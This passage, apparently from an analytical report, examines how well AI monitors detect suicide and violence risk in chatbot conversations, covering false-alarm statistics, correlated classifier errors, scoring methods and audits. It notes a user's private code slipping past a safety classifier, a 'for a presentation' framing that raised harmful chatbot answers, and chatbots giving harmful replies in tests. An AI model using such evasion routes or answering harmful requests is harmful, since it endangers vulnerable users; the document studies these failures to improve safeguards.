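The same numbers limit how well explicit statements could predict death. If all 1,540 deaths came from the 1.2 million users, the PPV would be one in 780. If half did, it would be about one in 1,560, which is close to the average for everyone who walked into the Stockholm department and more than thirty times better than the invented monitor. This favours the monitors, because talk of suicide could be much more informative on a general chat service, where hardly anyone mentions it, than in an emergency department, where many patients who will survive the week also do. But nobody knows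 what share of the people who die say anything explicit to a chatbot beforehand.

The 1.2 million figure is uncertain. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially and that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on counts of such rare conversations. If its detection method wrongly counted 0.1% of users, 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be false positives. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still based its figure of more than a million on the October 2025 data. If the share stayed the same, 1.2 billion users would include 1.8 million people with explicit signs.

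### Checking every message

A monitor that reads a long conversation gets a new chance to be wrong at every turn. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per turn, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 turns is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

A monitor with a specificity of 99.9% at each check would still raise a false alarm in nearly one in five long, harmless conversations. False alarms also accumulate over longer periods, so a monitor that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless users each week would flag 93% of them at least once in a year.

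Both calculations assume that errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm on one turn makes another no more likely. In practice errors cluster because they share causes. Suppose 1% of harmless conversations are with people writing dark fiction, and the monitor wrongly flags a tenth of the turns in those conversations and no turns in the others. The average false alarm rate is still 0.1% per turn, but the monitor flags only about 1% of harmless conversations, each about twenty times. If errors were perfectly correlated within conversations, the monitor would flag every turn in 0.1% of harmless conversations and no turns in the rest.

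Correlation therefore reduces how many harmless people are flagged, but it also removes most of the benefit of repeated checks for people in danger. If a monitor had an independent 50% chance of detecting a suicidal user on each turn, it would catch 99.9% of them within ten turns. A user who writes in a way the monitor doesn't recognise may be missed on all ten. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who had assigned shapes and colours to different kinds and levels of self-harm risk. When the person later used only the code, the safety classifier did not flag the messages. Most of the researchers worked for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, the mental-health chatbot in the study.

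Carrying information between checks also links their errors. OpenAI's safety summaries carry notes on earlier warning signs into later conversations, and OpenAI takes experts' advice on how long that context should count. These notes should help when a user hints at a plan on Monday and says something ambiguous on Thursday. But if Monday's note is mistaken, Thursday's check is more likely to be wrong.

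A company can reduce random errors by running a model several times and requiring most of the runs to agree. Slingshot did this in its audit of past conversations, where its stricter rule needed three flags out of four. Repeated runs don't help with a passage that the model misreads every time.

### What a second test adds

If two tests are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 10, a flag from both multiplies the odds by 100. That raises a yearly risk of 0.01% to about 1%, ten times the positive predictive value of one test.

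In the ChatGPT example, the second test would cut the number of people flagged from 40 million to about 2 million, of whom one in 5,200 would die by suicide within the week. It would also miss half of the people the first test had correctly flagged. The two tests together would identify only 385 of the 1,540 people who would die, a combined sensitivity of 25%.

The calculation fails if both tests read the same text, because if the first wrongly flags a short story, the second often will too. The second test helps only to the extent that it can separate correct flags from false ones among the people the first has already flagged. Suppose it flags 80% of the people the first flagged correctly and 50% of those the first flagged wrongly. Its likelihood ratio among these people is only 1.6, even if it is 10 in the whole population, and the PPV rises from 0.1% to 0.16%.

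Research on language models suggests that shared errors are common, although most of it concerns tasks unrelated to suicide. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their combined votes held about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and adding judges beyond five had almost no benefit. Better models may not fix this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

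Switching to a different type of software may not be enough either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models and a different kind of automated judge, called a decision model, graded work against the same written criteria, and the language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors. In *Beyond the Flag*, a majority vote among three language models on suicide forum posts reached a macro F1 of 0.542, slightly below the best single model's 0.562.

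An operator can't detect these shared mistakes by checking whether its models agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that when models are consistently wrong in the same way, their outputs don't contradict each other, and methods that estimate accuracy from agreement fail.

A human reviewer, such as those described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* who check alerts, is probably more independent of the software than a second model. The reviewer can recognise a joke or a film plot that the software treated as literal. But a reviewer who sees only the conversation can't learn what the user left out. Asking the user a direct question adds new information, and so would a call from someone who knows them. A second test probably needs such information to approach a further ratio of 10.

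### When the target is what the user says

Supporters of clinical scales can accept all the numbers so far, because they claim only that the scales measure what a person says now. The PPV for expressed suicidal intent can be much higher than the PPV for death, because expressed intent is more common and most of the evidence for it is in the text.

The Slingshot study measured this kind of PPV on real conversations with Ash. Clinicians read 600 conversations randomly drawn from 20,000, without knowing how the software had classified them, and found suicidal or self-harm content in six (1%). The language model that Slingshot used as a judge had flagged 11 of the 600, including all six. Its PPV was 55% and its specificity was 99.2%.

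This is a much better result than anything in suicide prediction, but it rests on six cases. The 95% confidence interval for the PPV is about 23% to 83%, and the interval Stamatis and colleagues give for sensitivity starts at 54%. The judge was also part of an after-the-fact audit, while a different classifier monitors Ash's conversations as they happen. The study doesn't report how many of that classifier's flags were correct.

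People who use a mental-health app are more likely to mention self-harm than people asking a chatbot for recipes. If the same judge worked equally well on a service where 0.15% of users expressed suicidal intent, the PPV would fall:

PPV = 0.15% ÷ (0.15% + 99.85% × 0.84%) ≈ 15%

Assuming the judge misses nobody, its false-alarm rate of 0.84% means that about one in seven flagged people would be expressing suicidal intent. The comparison is rough, because Slingshot counted conversations and included self-harm without suicidal intent, while OpenAI counted users. Still, rarity also increases the share of false alarms when a monitor judges expressed severity. OpenAI similarly notes that even a very accurate test for a disease affecting one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

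A PPV of 50% for expressed intent at that base rate would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.15%. That is achievable, but predicting deaths with the same PPV is not. A monitor can easily rule out ordinary conversations about cooking or spreadsheets, and most of the remaining false alarms should involve fiction, jokes and worry about other people. The same flags could then have a PPV of 50% for expressed intent and well under 0.1% for death within a week. The lowest PPV an operator can accept depends on how it responds to a flag.

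The choice of cut-off changes both figures. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* that when its safeguards failed to block content, the usual cause was a classifier that underestimated the content's severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. Slingshot's audit gives some idea of how a lower threshold affects false alarms. Among conversations that the live classifier had not flagged, clinicians confirmed 16% of the judge's flags when one flag in four runs was enough, and 51% when three were required. The two batches came from different months, so the threshold may not explain all of the difference.

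### Violence and very rare attacks

The same formula works for violence, but the answer depends heavily on what counts as violence. Suppose 1% of users commit a violent offence each year, a rate invented for easy arithmetic. In a group of 800 million, about 154,000 would offend in a given week, and a test with a likelihood ratio of 10 would flag 40 million people, of whom 77,000 would offend. The PPV would be about one in 520, a hundred times higher than for suicide because the outcome is a hundred times as common.

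Mass attacks are far rarer. If 100 of the 800 million users carried one out in a year, there would be about two attackers in an average week. The same test would flag 40 million people to find one attacker. Even a test that never missed an attacker and wrongly flagged only one harmless user in 10,000 would flag 80,000 people a week. To reach a PPV of 1%, it could wrongly flag at most one harmless user in about four million.

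A longer window helps, since someone may plan an attack for months and a flag three months ahead can still be useful. But even over a whole year, the original test's PPV would be only one in 800,000.

An operator can raise the PPV by acting only on the most alarming cases. OpenAI made about 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week. Even if every referral concerned a real threat, together they would cover almost none of the violence that 1.2 billion people commit. Such strict criteria may be reasonable for calling the police, but a low number of referrals doesn't show that the monitor detects most of the dangerous users.

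The supporters' answer also applies to violence. A monitor could have a high PPV for "this user has threatened a named person" even if few of those users would ever act, and a reviewer can check such a flag by reading the conversation. But OpenAI published figures for suicide without estimating how many users express violent intent, and the Slingshot audit covered only suicide and self-harm. Violent language also appears in games, fiction, history and ordinary anger, so false alarms may be harder to avoid.

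### Data that would settle the question

For expressed severity, companies could mostly answer this question by copying the random-sample audit. Clinicians would read a sample of flagged conversations to measure PPV and a sample of unflagged ones to look for missed cases, without knowing which conversations had been flagged. The unflagged sample has to be large. When reviewers find no missed cases in n conversations, the true rate of missed cases is probably below 3 ÷ n. With 600 conversations, that limit is 0.5%, more than three times the 0.15% of ChatGPT users who show explicit signs. An audit of that size could therefore find no missed cases even if the monitor missed every suicidal user. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the base rate would take about 20,000 conversations.

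Companies that use two stages would also need to publish how the second stage performs on cases the first has flagged, with separate figures for the first stage's correct flags and its false alarms. An overall accuracy figure for each stage doesn't show whether the two stages make the same mistakes. Outsiders currently lack even simpler numbers. For example, OpenAI told NPR that adoption of the trusted contact feature had been good but did not say how many people had signed up.

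Deaths are much harder to study. Researchers would have to link conversations to death records, as the Stockholm team did with hospital visits, and users would have to consent. At a yearly rate of 0.01%, a panel of a million users would include about 100 suicides a year, or about two a week. Following only flagged users would be more efficient. If the PPV were at its ceiling of one in 780, researchers would have to follow about 78,000 flags to see 100 deaths within a week of a flag. That study would measure PPV but not missed cases, and the users who agreed to take part might differ from those who refused.

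No feasible panel would contain enough cases of mass attacks, but researchers could still measure how many harmless users a monitor flags. That number limits how high the monitor's PPV can be, even if it catches every attacker.

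## What a monitor can read from a long conversation

A clinician who is missing an answer to an item on a risk scale can ask the patient or check the file. A conversation monitor has only the text, so it cannot rate an item that the text never addresses. Long conversations are also harder to rate because two remarks that matter only together may be hundreds of messages apart.

### Which items a conversation reveals

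The table sorts the items of the C-SSRS and the HCR-20 by how an assessor would usually get the answer. The sorting is rough because users can volunteer any of these answers, and some will describe a plan without being asked.

| Part of the instrument | Users often say it | Somebody usually has to ask | It takes records or another informant |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SSRS screener | Wish to be dead; suicidal thoughts | Thoughts about how; intention to act; plan; recent suicidal behaviour | |
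| C-SSRS, full version only | | How often the thoughts come, how long they last, how far the person can control them | Physical harm from an earlier attempt |
| HCR-20, historical | Employment; relationships; violent attitudes | Substance use; traumatic experiences | Violence; other antisocial behaviour; major mental disorder; personality disorder; response to treatment or supervision |
| HCR-20, clinical | Violent ideation or intent; instability | Insight; symptoms of major mental disorder | Response to treatment or supervision |
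| HCR-20, risk management | Stress or coping; personal support | Living situation; professional services and plans | Response to treatment or supervision |

Users are most likely to volunteer information on the two suicide screener items that indicate only low risk. They usually have to be asked about the four items that would raise the rating. If the software treats silence as a "no", it will rate a user who writes only that they wish they were dead as low risk, although an interviewer would have kept asking. A monitor therefore needs a third value, "unknown", much as HCR-20 assessors leave out items on which they have no reliable information.

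Answers do get into the text when somebody asks for them. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, studied 100 complete counselling histories from krisenchat, a German crisis text line for young people where the lead researcher worked. Four trained raters scored each history on the Nurses' Global Assessment of Suicide Risk, a list of 16 risk factors. The study's appendix, *Large Language Models in Automated Suicide Risk Factor Monitoring*, reports that the raters agreed perfectly on who had a suicide plan and nearly as well on suicidal thoughts and earlier attempts. These young people were talking to counsellors, who could ask. (The appendix also puts the raters' agreement on the total score at about zero, which is hard to square with the rest, so its figures deserve some caution.)

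The researchers then gave the same task to Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model from 2023. It found only 38% to 44% of the high-risk histories, depending on the style of the prompt. That figure counts only exact matches, so a high-risk history that the model rated "very high" is a miss. Averaged over all four risk levels, the model got about 44% right when it reasoned step by step, and 23% and 26% with the other two prompts. Those two scores are about what guessing would get, since each level had 25 histories.

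The results for single factors are more useful. The ranges cover the three prompts.

| Risk factor | Found when present | Cleared when absent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suicidal thoughts | 56–70% | 83–100% |
| Suicide plan | 22–34% | 92–97% |
| Earlier suicide attempts | 24–37% | 93–100% |
| Substance use | 61–79% | 89–96% |
| Hopelessness | 77–88% | 10–23% |
| Depression | 79–85% | 15–44% |

The model missed at least two-thirds of the plans that human raters found in the same transcripts. It also marked hopelessness and depression as present in nearly everyone. Each of these factors adds three points on this scale, so wrongly marking both adds six, which is enough to move a low-risk person to moderate.

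Much of this failure probably occurred because the model received only excerpts of each history. For each question, the software retrieved five passages of up to 500 tokens each, less than 2,000 words in all. In the very-high-risk group, the median history had 370 messages from the young person and 303 from counsellors. If the young person mentioned a plan only once, in unexpected words, the software might not have retrieved it. Newer models can read whole histories and should do better, though nobody has repeated the test with one.

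Chatbots also ask about suicide risk less often than they should. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), who all work for Spring Health, the developer of the VERA-MH rubric, tested the rubric on 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. In half of the conversations, a language-model judge rated the chatbot as failing to clarify whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe. Human services have the same weakness. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* notes that guidelines call for at least three questions about suicide risk, and that crisis services vary widely in following them.

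### Fiction, jokes, codes and silence

Fiction can lead a monitor to raise a false alarm or miss real danger. A novelist with no suicide plan may give one to a character, while somebody in real danger may find it easier to speak through a character. The C-SSRS rates the person, so the software has to work out whether the thoughts are the user's or only the character's. One useful sign is whether the character's circumstances match what the user has said about their own life, perhaps a hundred messages earlier. Role-play raises the same problem, and the chatbot may have written the darkest lines.

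A stated research purpose is weak evidence of intent. In Slingshot AI's study of its own chatbot, Ash, Stamatis and colleagues repeated a published test in which a user asks for harmful information and then adds that it is for a presentation. The share of harmful answers rose from 6% to 12% for Ash and from 20% to 31% for GPT-5, but fell slightly for GPT-5.2. A monitor that cleared everyone who mentioned an essay would be just as easy to evade. Since most people who mention an essay are writing one, the monitor has to judge by what the user said before the question. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 simply answered the question in a test prompt where the user mentions losing a job and then asks for facts in a way that hints at suicide.

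Jokes and exaggeration should be easier to separate from suicidal talk, since people who write that a deadline is killing them are nearly always complaining about the deadline. The model judge in the Ash study has instructions to ignore such phrases, but also to treat repeated returns to the subject of death as a warning sign, so a nightly joke might count as one where a single joke would not. General distress is harder to separate from suicidal talk. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, a language model distinguished the two poorly until the researchers added labelled examples to its prompt.

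When a user writes about somebody else, a monitor should interpret suicide and violence differently. A user worried about a suicidal friend has no suicidal thoughts of her own to grade, and needs advice on how to help. But if a user reports that her brother intends to attack his supervisor, the threat may be real even though the user is harmless, and scoring the user on the HCR-20 would not detect it.

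Understanding coded language can require earlier messages. Ash's safety classifier missed one user's private code of shapes and colours, but the chatbot recognised the code and gave crisis resources, probably because it could draw on the user's earlier explanation. Both would have missed a code that nobody had explained.

Ordinary short answers cause the same problem. Ash's classifier reads the user's messages but not the chatbot's, so if the chatbot asks directly about suicide and the user types "yeah", the classifier receives only "yeah". If an operator wants its chatbot to ask the C-SSRS questions, the monitor has to read both sides of the conversation.

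Silence is the hardest thing for a monitor to interpret, because a user who stops typing after a dark remark may have gone to bed, called a friend or come to harm, and the text is the same in each case. Denial is only slightly more informative. The Ash judge is told to treat a clear denial of intent as strongly reassuring unless there is evidence to the contrary, such as active planning. That is sensible for most users, but many of the patients who denied suicidal thoughts in the study by Lindh and colleagues had just attempted suicide. Morrin and colleagues also point out that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

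A chat log can also contain more than a clinical interview. Sophie Rottenberg's mother told NPR that she had known about her daughter's sleeplessness and anxiety and, by Thanksgiving, her depression. Sophie had written about her suicidal thoughts only in her conversations with ChatGPT.

### Three ways of scoring over time

The simplest monitor scores each message separately and flags it if the score reaches the threshold. This catches a sudden, explicit statement immediately but misses anything that depends on an earlier message, including the code and the "yeah".

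A sliding window scores the most recent messages, such as the last 20, as one block and moves along as new messages arrive. It can connect an answer to its question but misses everything before the window. A wider window recovers older remarks but buries them in ordinary talk. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) compares this problem to looking for a needle in a haystack.

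The third method carries a running total, or stored state, which rises with each worrying message and decays in between:

new state = old state × 0.5^(n ÷ h) + score of the new message

Here n is the number of messages since the last update and h is the half-life, the number of messages after which an old score counts half as much.

In an invented example, a woman exchanges 150 messages with a chatbot over a few days. The monitor scores each message from 0 to 5 and flags at 3, and its stored state decays by half every 50 messages. Most of her conversation is about work and recipes, and those messages score 0.

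| Message | What she writes about | Score | Total over last 20 messages | Stored state |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | Sleeping badly since a break-up | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 60 | Cancelling all her subscriptions | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 90 | A letter thanking her sister for everything | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 120 | Finding someone to take her dog for good | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 140 | Feeling calm for the first time in months | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
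| 150 | Turning down an invitation for next week because she won't be around | 1 | 2 | 3.4 |

No single message comes near the threshold, and the 20-message window never gets above 2. The stored state crosses 3 at message 150. A 50-message window would also have reached 3 by then, but a stored state with a half-life of ten messages would have peaked at 1.6. The operator's choice of window or half-life therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the individual scores.

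She may be moving abroad at the weekend. Every message in the table fits that explanation, and no scoring method can rule it out. The chatbot should ask what is happening next week and, if the answer leaves any doubt, ask directly about suicide.

Repeating a mild sign can also raise a running total as much as showing a severe one. With the same settings, someone who made one mild complaint about sleep every 25 messages would trigger a flag on the seventh complaint. Someone who complained every 30 messages would never trigger one, because the state levels off at about 2.9. The total doesn't show that the woman gave six different signs while the poor sleeper gave the same one seven times.

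A monitor can avoid this by storing words instead of a number, as OpenAI's safety summaries do. A model that reads "has cancelled subscriptions, is giving away her dog" next to the latest message can consider whether the signs are connected. But an error in a stored note also affects later assessments. OpenAI reports that across more than 4,000 evaluations, its summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy.

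Ash combines the first method with a very short memory. A fast model flags possibly relevant messages, and a slower language model checks them. Once the second model confirms a suicide risk, the system monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns or until the session ends. If the user changes the subject for six messages and then comes back with something vague, the closer monitoring will already have ended.

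### Past-month items and reassessment

The C-SSRS sets the risk band by the most serious "yes" rather than by a total like these. A monitor that follows the scale would record, for each item, the answer, the message that supports it and the date of the event.

That date has to come from the event. If a user writes on 1 June that they thought about how to kill themselves two weeks earlier, the past-month item should lapse around 17 June. A monitor that counted from the message would keep it until July. After the item lapses, the answer should go back to "unknown", since nobody has established that the thoughts stopped. Recent suicidal behaviour would lapse after three months, but the monitor would keep the record that it happened.

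If evidence decayed with a half-life of a week, a suicide plan would lose about 95% of its weight within a month, whereas the C-SSRS counts it in full for a month and then drops it. Neither pattern matches how danger actually fades, which probably depends on what has happened in the meantime.

An operator would also have to decide how to treat suicidal thoughts that a user describes as over. The Ash judge is instructed not to flag thoughts that are clearly in the past, but to be cautious about those from the last few days or weeks. On the C-SSRS, a thought from three weeks ago counts as much as one from this morning. A company could reasonably choose either rule, but if it chose the Ash rule, it would not be applying the C-SSRS.

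Applied strictly, the C-SSRS would give the woman in the example no risk band. She hasn't said that she wishes to be dead or that she has thought of suicide. Giving away her dog and writing to her sister could count as preparation under the sixth item, but only if she means to die, which is what the monitor is meant to detect. The scale is most useful here as a list of questions for the chatbot to ask.

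Reassessment can happen on a schedule or in response to events. HCR-20 assessors set a date for the next assessment, and nurses using ward checklists repeat their ratings daily. A chat service could ask again the next time a user returns after a serious answer, or whenever a new sign of risk appears. It would have to ask sparingly, because the VERA-MH rubric penalises needless repetition.

### Tests on whole conversations

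The largest test on real conversations is the Ash audit. Stamatis and colleagues took 20,000 conversations from users who had consented to research and used a model to assess each one four times. A conversation counted as flagged if at least one of the four assessments flagged it in the September batch, or at least three in the December batch. Clinicians then read the conversations that the model had flagged but the live classifier had not.

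| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also flagged by the live classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Suicide or self-harm content confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In 77 of the 80 confirmed cases, the chatbot had given crisis resources without help from the classifier. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one of them, the only sign was the abbreviation "SH" in the user's last message.

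This is good evidence that two systems with different views of the conversation catch more than one does, but weaker evidence for the classifier alone. Among the conversations the judge flagged, the classifier caught at most 456 of 536 genuine cases (85%), assuming that all 456 flags it shared with the judge were correct. The company's headline failure rate of 0.38% divides the three failures by all 800 flags, although clinicians found no risk content in 264 of those conversations.

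In this part of the study, clinicians read only conversations that the judge had flagged, so these figures leave out cases that both the judge and the classifier missed. Stamatis and colleagues therefore describe their failure rate as a lower bound. The audit also didn't measure how many of the live classifier's flags were false alarms.

Szoke and colleagues built and tested ASTRA, a monitor that has GPT-5 read a complete conversation and mark eight kinds of risky behaviour by the user or the chatbot. Three clinicians wrote 100 test conversations of roughly 15 to 60 turns, with instructions to make about half of the risky behaviour subtle. Sensitivity ranged from 0.55 to 1.00, and the lowest figure was for rude or inappropriate remarks by the chatbot in one round of testing. ASTRA found every conversation in which the user showed thoughts of self-harm and raised no false alarms on the rest.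 It found 94% of the conversations in which the user showed thoughts of harming others.

These results come from about 21 conversations with self-harm and 17 with harm to others. The confidence interval for the perfect score starts at 0.84. A clinician who writes a "subtle" hint into a script knows it is there, and may make it easier to find than a real user would. ASTRA's yes-or-no labels don't measure how serious the thoughts are.

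Both the Ash judge and ASTRA read finished conversations. A live monitor has to decide at message 90 without knowing what comes at message 150, so a fair test would also measure how many messages passed between the first sign of risk and the flag.

In the VERA-MH study, clinicians and a model judge rated how safely a chatbot behaved, not how much danger the user was in. Clinicians agreed with each other at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, and the model judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The simulated users were supposed to vary in how openly they disclosed their thoughts, but clinicians saw the intended level in only about 37% of ratings. A benchmark has to portray guarded users reliably because they are the ones a monitor is most likely to miss.

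### Risk that builds gradually

Morrin and colleagues argue that most safety tests would miss a conversation like the woman's. Many tests grade a single reply, and newer ones often stop after five turns, but the harmful conversations that clinicians describe can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Grading only the last reply doesn't show when the first warning sign appeared or whether the chatbot responded to it. They propose that researchers report results turn by turn, check short tests against longer conversations, and count the turns before the first sign of high risk.

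The article is an opinion piece with no new experiment, but it cites some supporting evidence. In OpenAI's 40-turn test of suicide and self-harm conversations, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation got longer, while the October version held steady. Long tests can therefore reveal faults that short ones miss, and developers can fix at least some of them.

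*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) examined how chatbots respond when suicidal thoughts become a plan. A language model played six invented people in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The person had passive suicidal thoughts in half of the conversations and an explicit plan in the other half. Another model judged whether each chatbot's replies matched the seriousness of what the person had said.

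| Chatbot | Risk fully recognised, suicidal thoughts | Risk fully recognised, explicit plan |
|---|---:|---:|
| Character.AI, three characters | 62–88% | 17–28% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% |

The drop for Character.AI, a companion service where users talk to invented characters, is alarming, since a plan ought to be easier to recognise than a passing wish. Part of the drop may come from the scoring. A conversation loses its "recognised" rating if the chatbot misses even one turn in which the user describes a plan or an attempt, and such turns should be rare in the other half of the test. Many of these conversations moved to "partially recognised", so the drop doesn't mean that Character.AI ignored most of the plans.

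Recognising the danger didn't make the chatbots safe. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, yet the judge counted five or more harmful behaviours in 83% of them. An operator therefore has to check separately whether a flag appears and what happens after it.

The study has two gaps for designers of monitors. It compares separate conversations at each stage, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot would notice one person moving from thoughts to a plan. The judge also graded every user message on a five-level risk scale, as a message-by-message monitor would, but nobody checked those grades against clinicians' ratings. Six experts reviewed only the definitions. Four of them accepted the definition of "early signs", the lowest agreement for any risk level, which fits the trouble software has at the lower end of the scale in the forum benchmark.

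OpenAI acknowledged in an April 2026 post on community safety that a message can look harmless while the wider pattern is worrying. In May it published results for updates that include safety summaries. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were in earlier conversations, the gains with GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively.

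These internal tests used deliberately difficult cases. OpenAI gives no starting levels, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the summaries. This is reassuring about reply quality, but it doesn't show how often the software wrongly treated a harmless user as at risk.

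An outside test suggests that relying on history can fail in the opposite way. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to a parent, but triggered no parent alerts. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

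The Institute infers that the alerts depend more on accumulated history than on how serious a message is. This inference could be wrong, because human reviewers also check these cases and may have dismissed brand-new accounts as tests. If it is right, a simple remedy is for the monitor to raise a flag when either the latest message or the stored state crosses its threshold, so that a user with no history can still be flagged.

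### A study to separate the causes of missed signs

When a monitor misses a suicide plan, either the user never mentioned it or the software overlooked it. Existing tests can't distinguish these two causes for chatbot users. *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention* adds that many studies use old data and don't separate suicidal thoughts, intent and behaviour.

A better study would recruit people who already use a chatbot and agree to share their conversations. Interviewers would ask them the C-SSRS questions at unpredictable times. Clinicians who didn't know the answers would read each conversation up to the moment of the interview and mark every item as yes, no or unknown. The three scoring methods would then run on the same text, one message at a time. Comparing the clinicians' marks with the interview answers would show what the text leaves out, and comparing them with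 the software's results would show what the software misses.

Patients at psychiatric emergency departments would be a practical group to start with. About a fifth of the Stockholm patients scored 3 or more on the C-SSRS, so 500 chatbot users from a similar department would include about 100 who had at least thought about how to kill themselves. Those 100 would be enough to estimate a monitor's sensitivity to within about ten percentage points. The researchers would also need to include ordinary users so they could count false alarms. Morrin and colleagues propose linking donated conversations to health records, including hospital admissions and self-harm.

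Violence would be harder to study this way. The Ash audit did not cover violence, and ASTRA's 17 conversations are too few to support firm conclusions. People are also less likely to tell an interviewer that they plan to hurt someone, especially if the interviewer may have to report it.

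## What false alarms and missed cases cost

The number of false alarms an operator should accept to reach one more person in danger depends on how the operator responds to an alarm. A user who doesn't need a help-line number can ignore it in a second, but an unnecessary police visit could do lasting damage.

### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability that a flagged person really is in the kind of danger the monitor looks for. Acting brings a benefit, B, if the person is in danger and has a cost, C, if they aren't. On average, acting does more good than harm when

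p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C ÷ (B + C)

The table applies this rule to five responses, using invented ratios of benefit to cost.

| Response | B for each unit of C | Act when p is above |
|---|---:|---:|
| Help-line banner | 999 | 0.1% |
| Human reading of the chat | 199 | 0.5% |
| Message to a relative | 39 | 2.5% |
| Police visit | 10 | 9.1% |
| Forced admission to hospital | 1 | 50% |

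With these ratios, a PPV of 5% is fifty times the minimum for showing a banner but too low for sending the police. People can reasonably disagree about the ratios. Someone who thinks a police visit does so little harm that B is 50 times C would send the police once the PPV reached about 2%.

B depends on both what is at stake and whether the response works. If a police visit would save one in twenty of the people who are about to die, B is a twentieth of the value of a life. Velupillai, Hadlaczky and colleagues (2019) reason similarly in *Risk Assessment Tools and Data-Driven Approaches for Predicting and Preventing Suicidal Behavior*. They argue that automated prediction can be powerful even with a low PPV because software can run on a large scale, and that its usefulness depends on how much the response costs and how well it works.

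The probability must also be for the harm that the response is meant to address. A banner might help anybody with suicidal thoughts, so the relevant probability is the PPV for suicidal intent. A police visit meant to stop somebody dying tonight requires a high probability of death or serious injury. On the earlier estimates for ChatGPT, at most one in 780 users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent would die within a week. The police threshold in the table is about 70 times higher. Reaching it would take much stronger evidence, such as a message that an attempt has begun.

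A monitor's average PPV can seem high enough to justify police visits even when some of the users it flags are at too little risk to justify one. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 users, of whom 200 have a 40% chance of being in danger and 800 have a 2% chance. The PPV is 9.6%, which seems to justify visiting all 1,000, but the rule justifies visits only to the 200 at higher risk.

Some precautions burden users so little that they should apply to everyone, without a monitor. OpenAI has done something like this with weapons information. Rijo reports that ChatGPT will withhold practical details from teenagers even when they show no sign of violent intent. This policy doesn't require predicting which teenagers are dangerous, but it slightly inconveniences every teenager with a harmless question.

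### Banners, changed replies and ended chats

When a user expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT refers them to the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain or an online directory of help lines elsewhere, according to OpenAI. Unneeded referrals waste very little time, even on a huge scale. In the earlier example, one in 52,000 flagged users would die by suicide within the week. If the referral prevented one in 1,000 of those deaths, it would have to be shown 52 million times to save one life. At two seconds each, users would spend a little over three years in total reading it, which most people would probably think worthwhile.

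A more serious harm is that a user who was starting to open up may take the banner as a hint to stop. If only one in 10,000 people who saw the banner stopped confiding for this reason, that would be 5,200 people for every life saved. The size of this effect would matter far more to the choice of threshold than reading time does. An operator could measure it by showing the banner to a random half of users with borderline flags and comparing what the two halves go on to disclose.

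If the assistant changes its reply, for example by asking directly about suicide, the user has to answer the question. A novelist may find it irritating, and a person who wanted advice about a suicidal friend may feel misunderstood. Users showed no preference in OpenAI's tests of its safety summaries, which suggests that mild changes bother few people. But serious harm to one user in a thousand would barely change an average over ordinary chats.

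Ending a chat is harsher, especially if the company also closes the account. When OpenAI decides that a user's offence warrants a ban, it may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. This can prevent a dangerous user from getting more help from ChatGPT. But the company can then no longer see what the user writes, the user can switch to another chatbot, and ChatGPT can't be used to find out what is going on. A user who has told nobody else may also lose the only conversation in which they were honest.

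Users can appeal bans, and the share of appeals that succeed would give a rough estimate of how many bans were mistakes. This estimate would probably be too low, because a frightened teenager or a person in crisis may not appeal.

### How much reviewers can read

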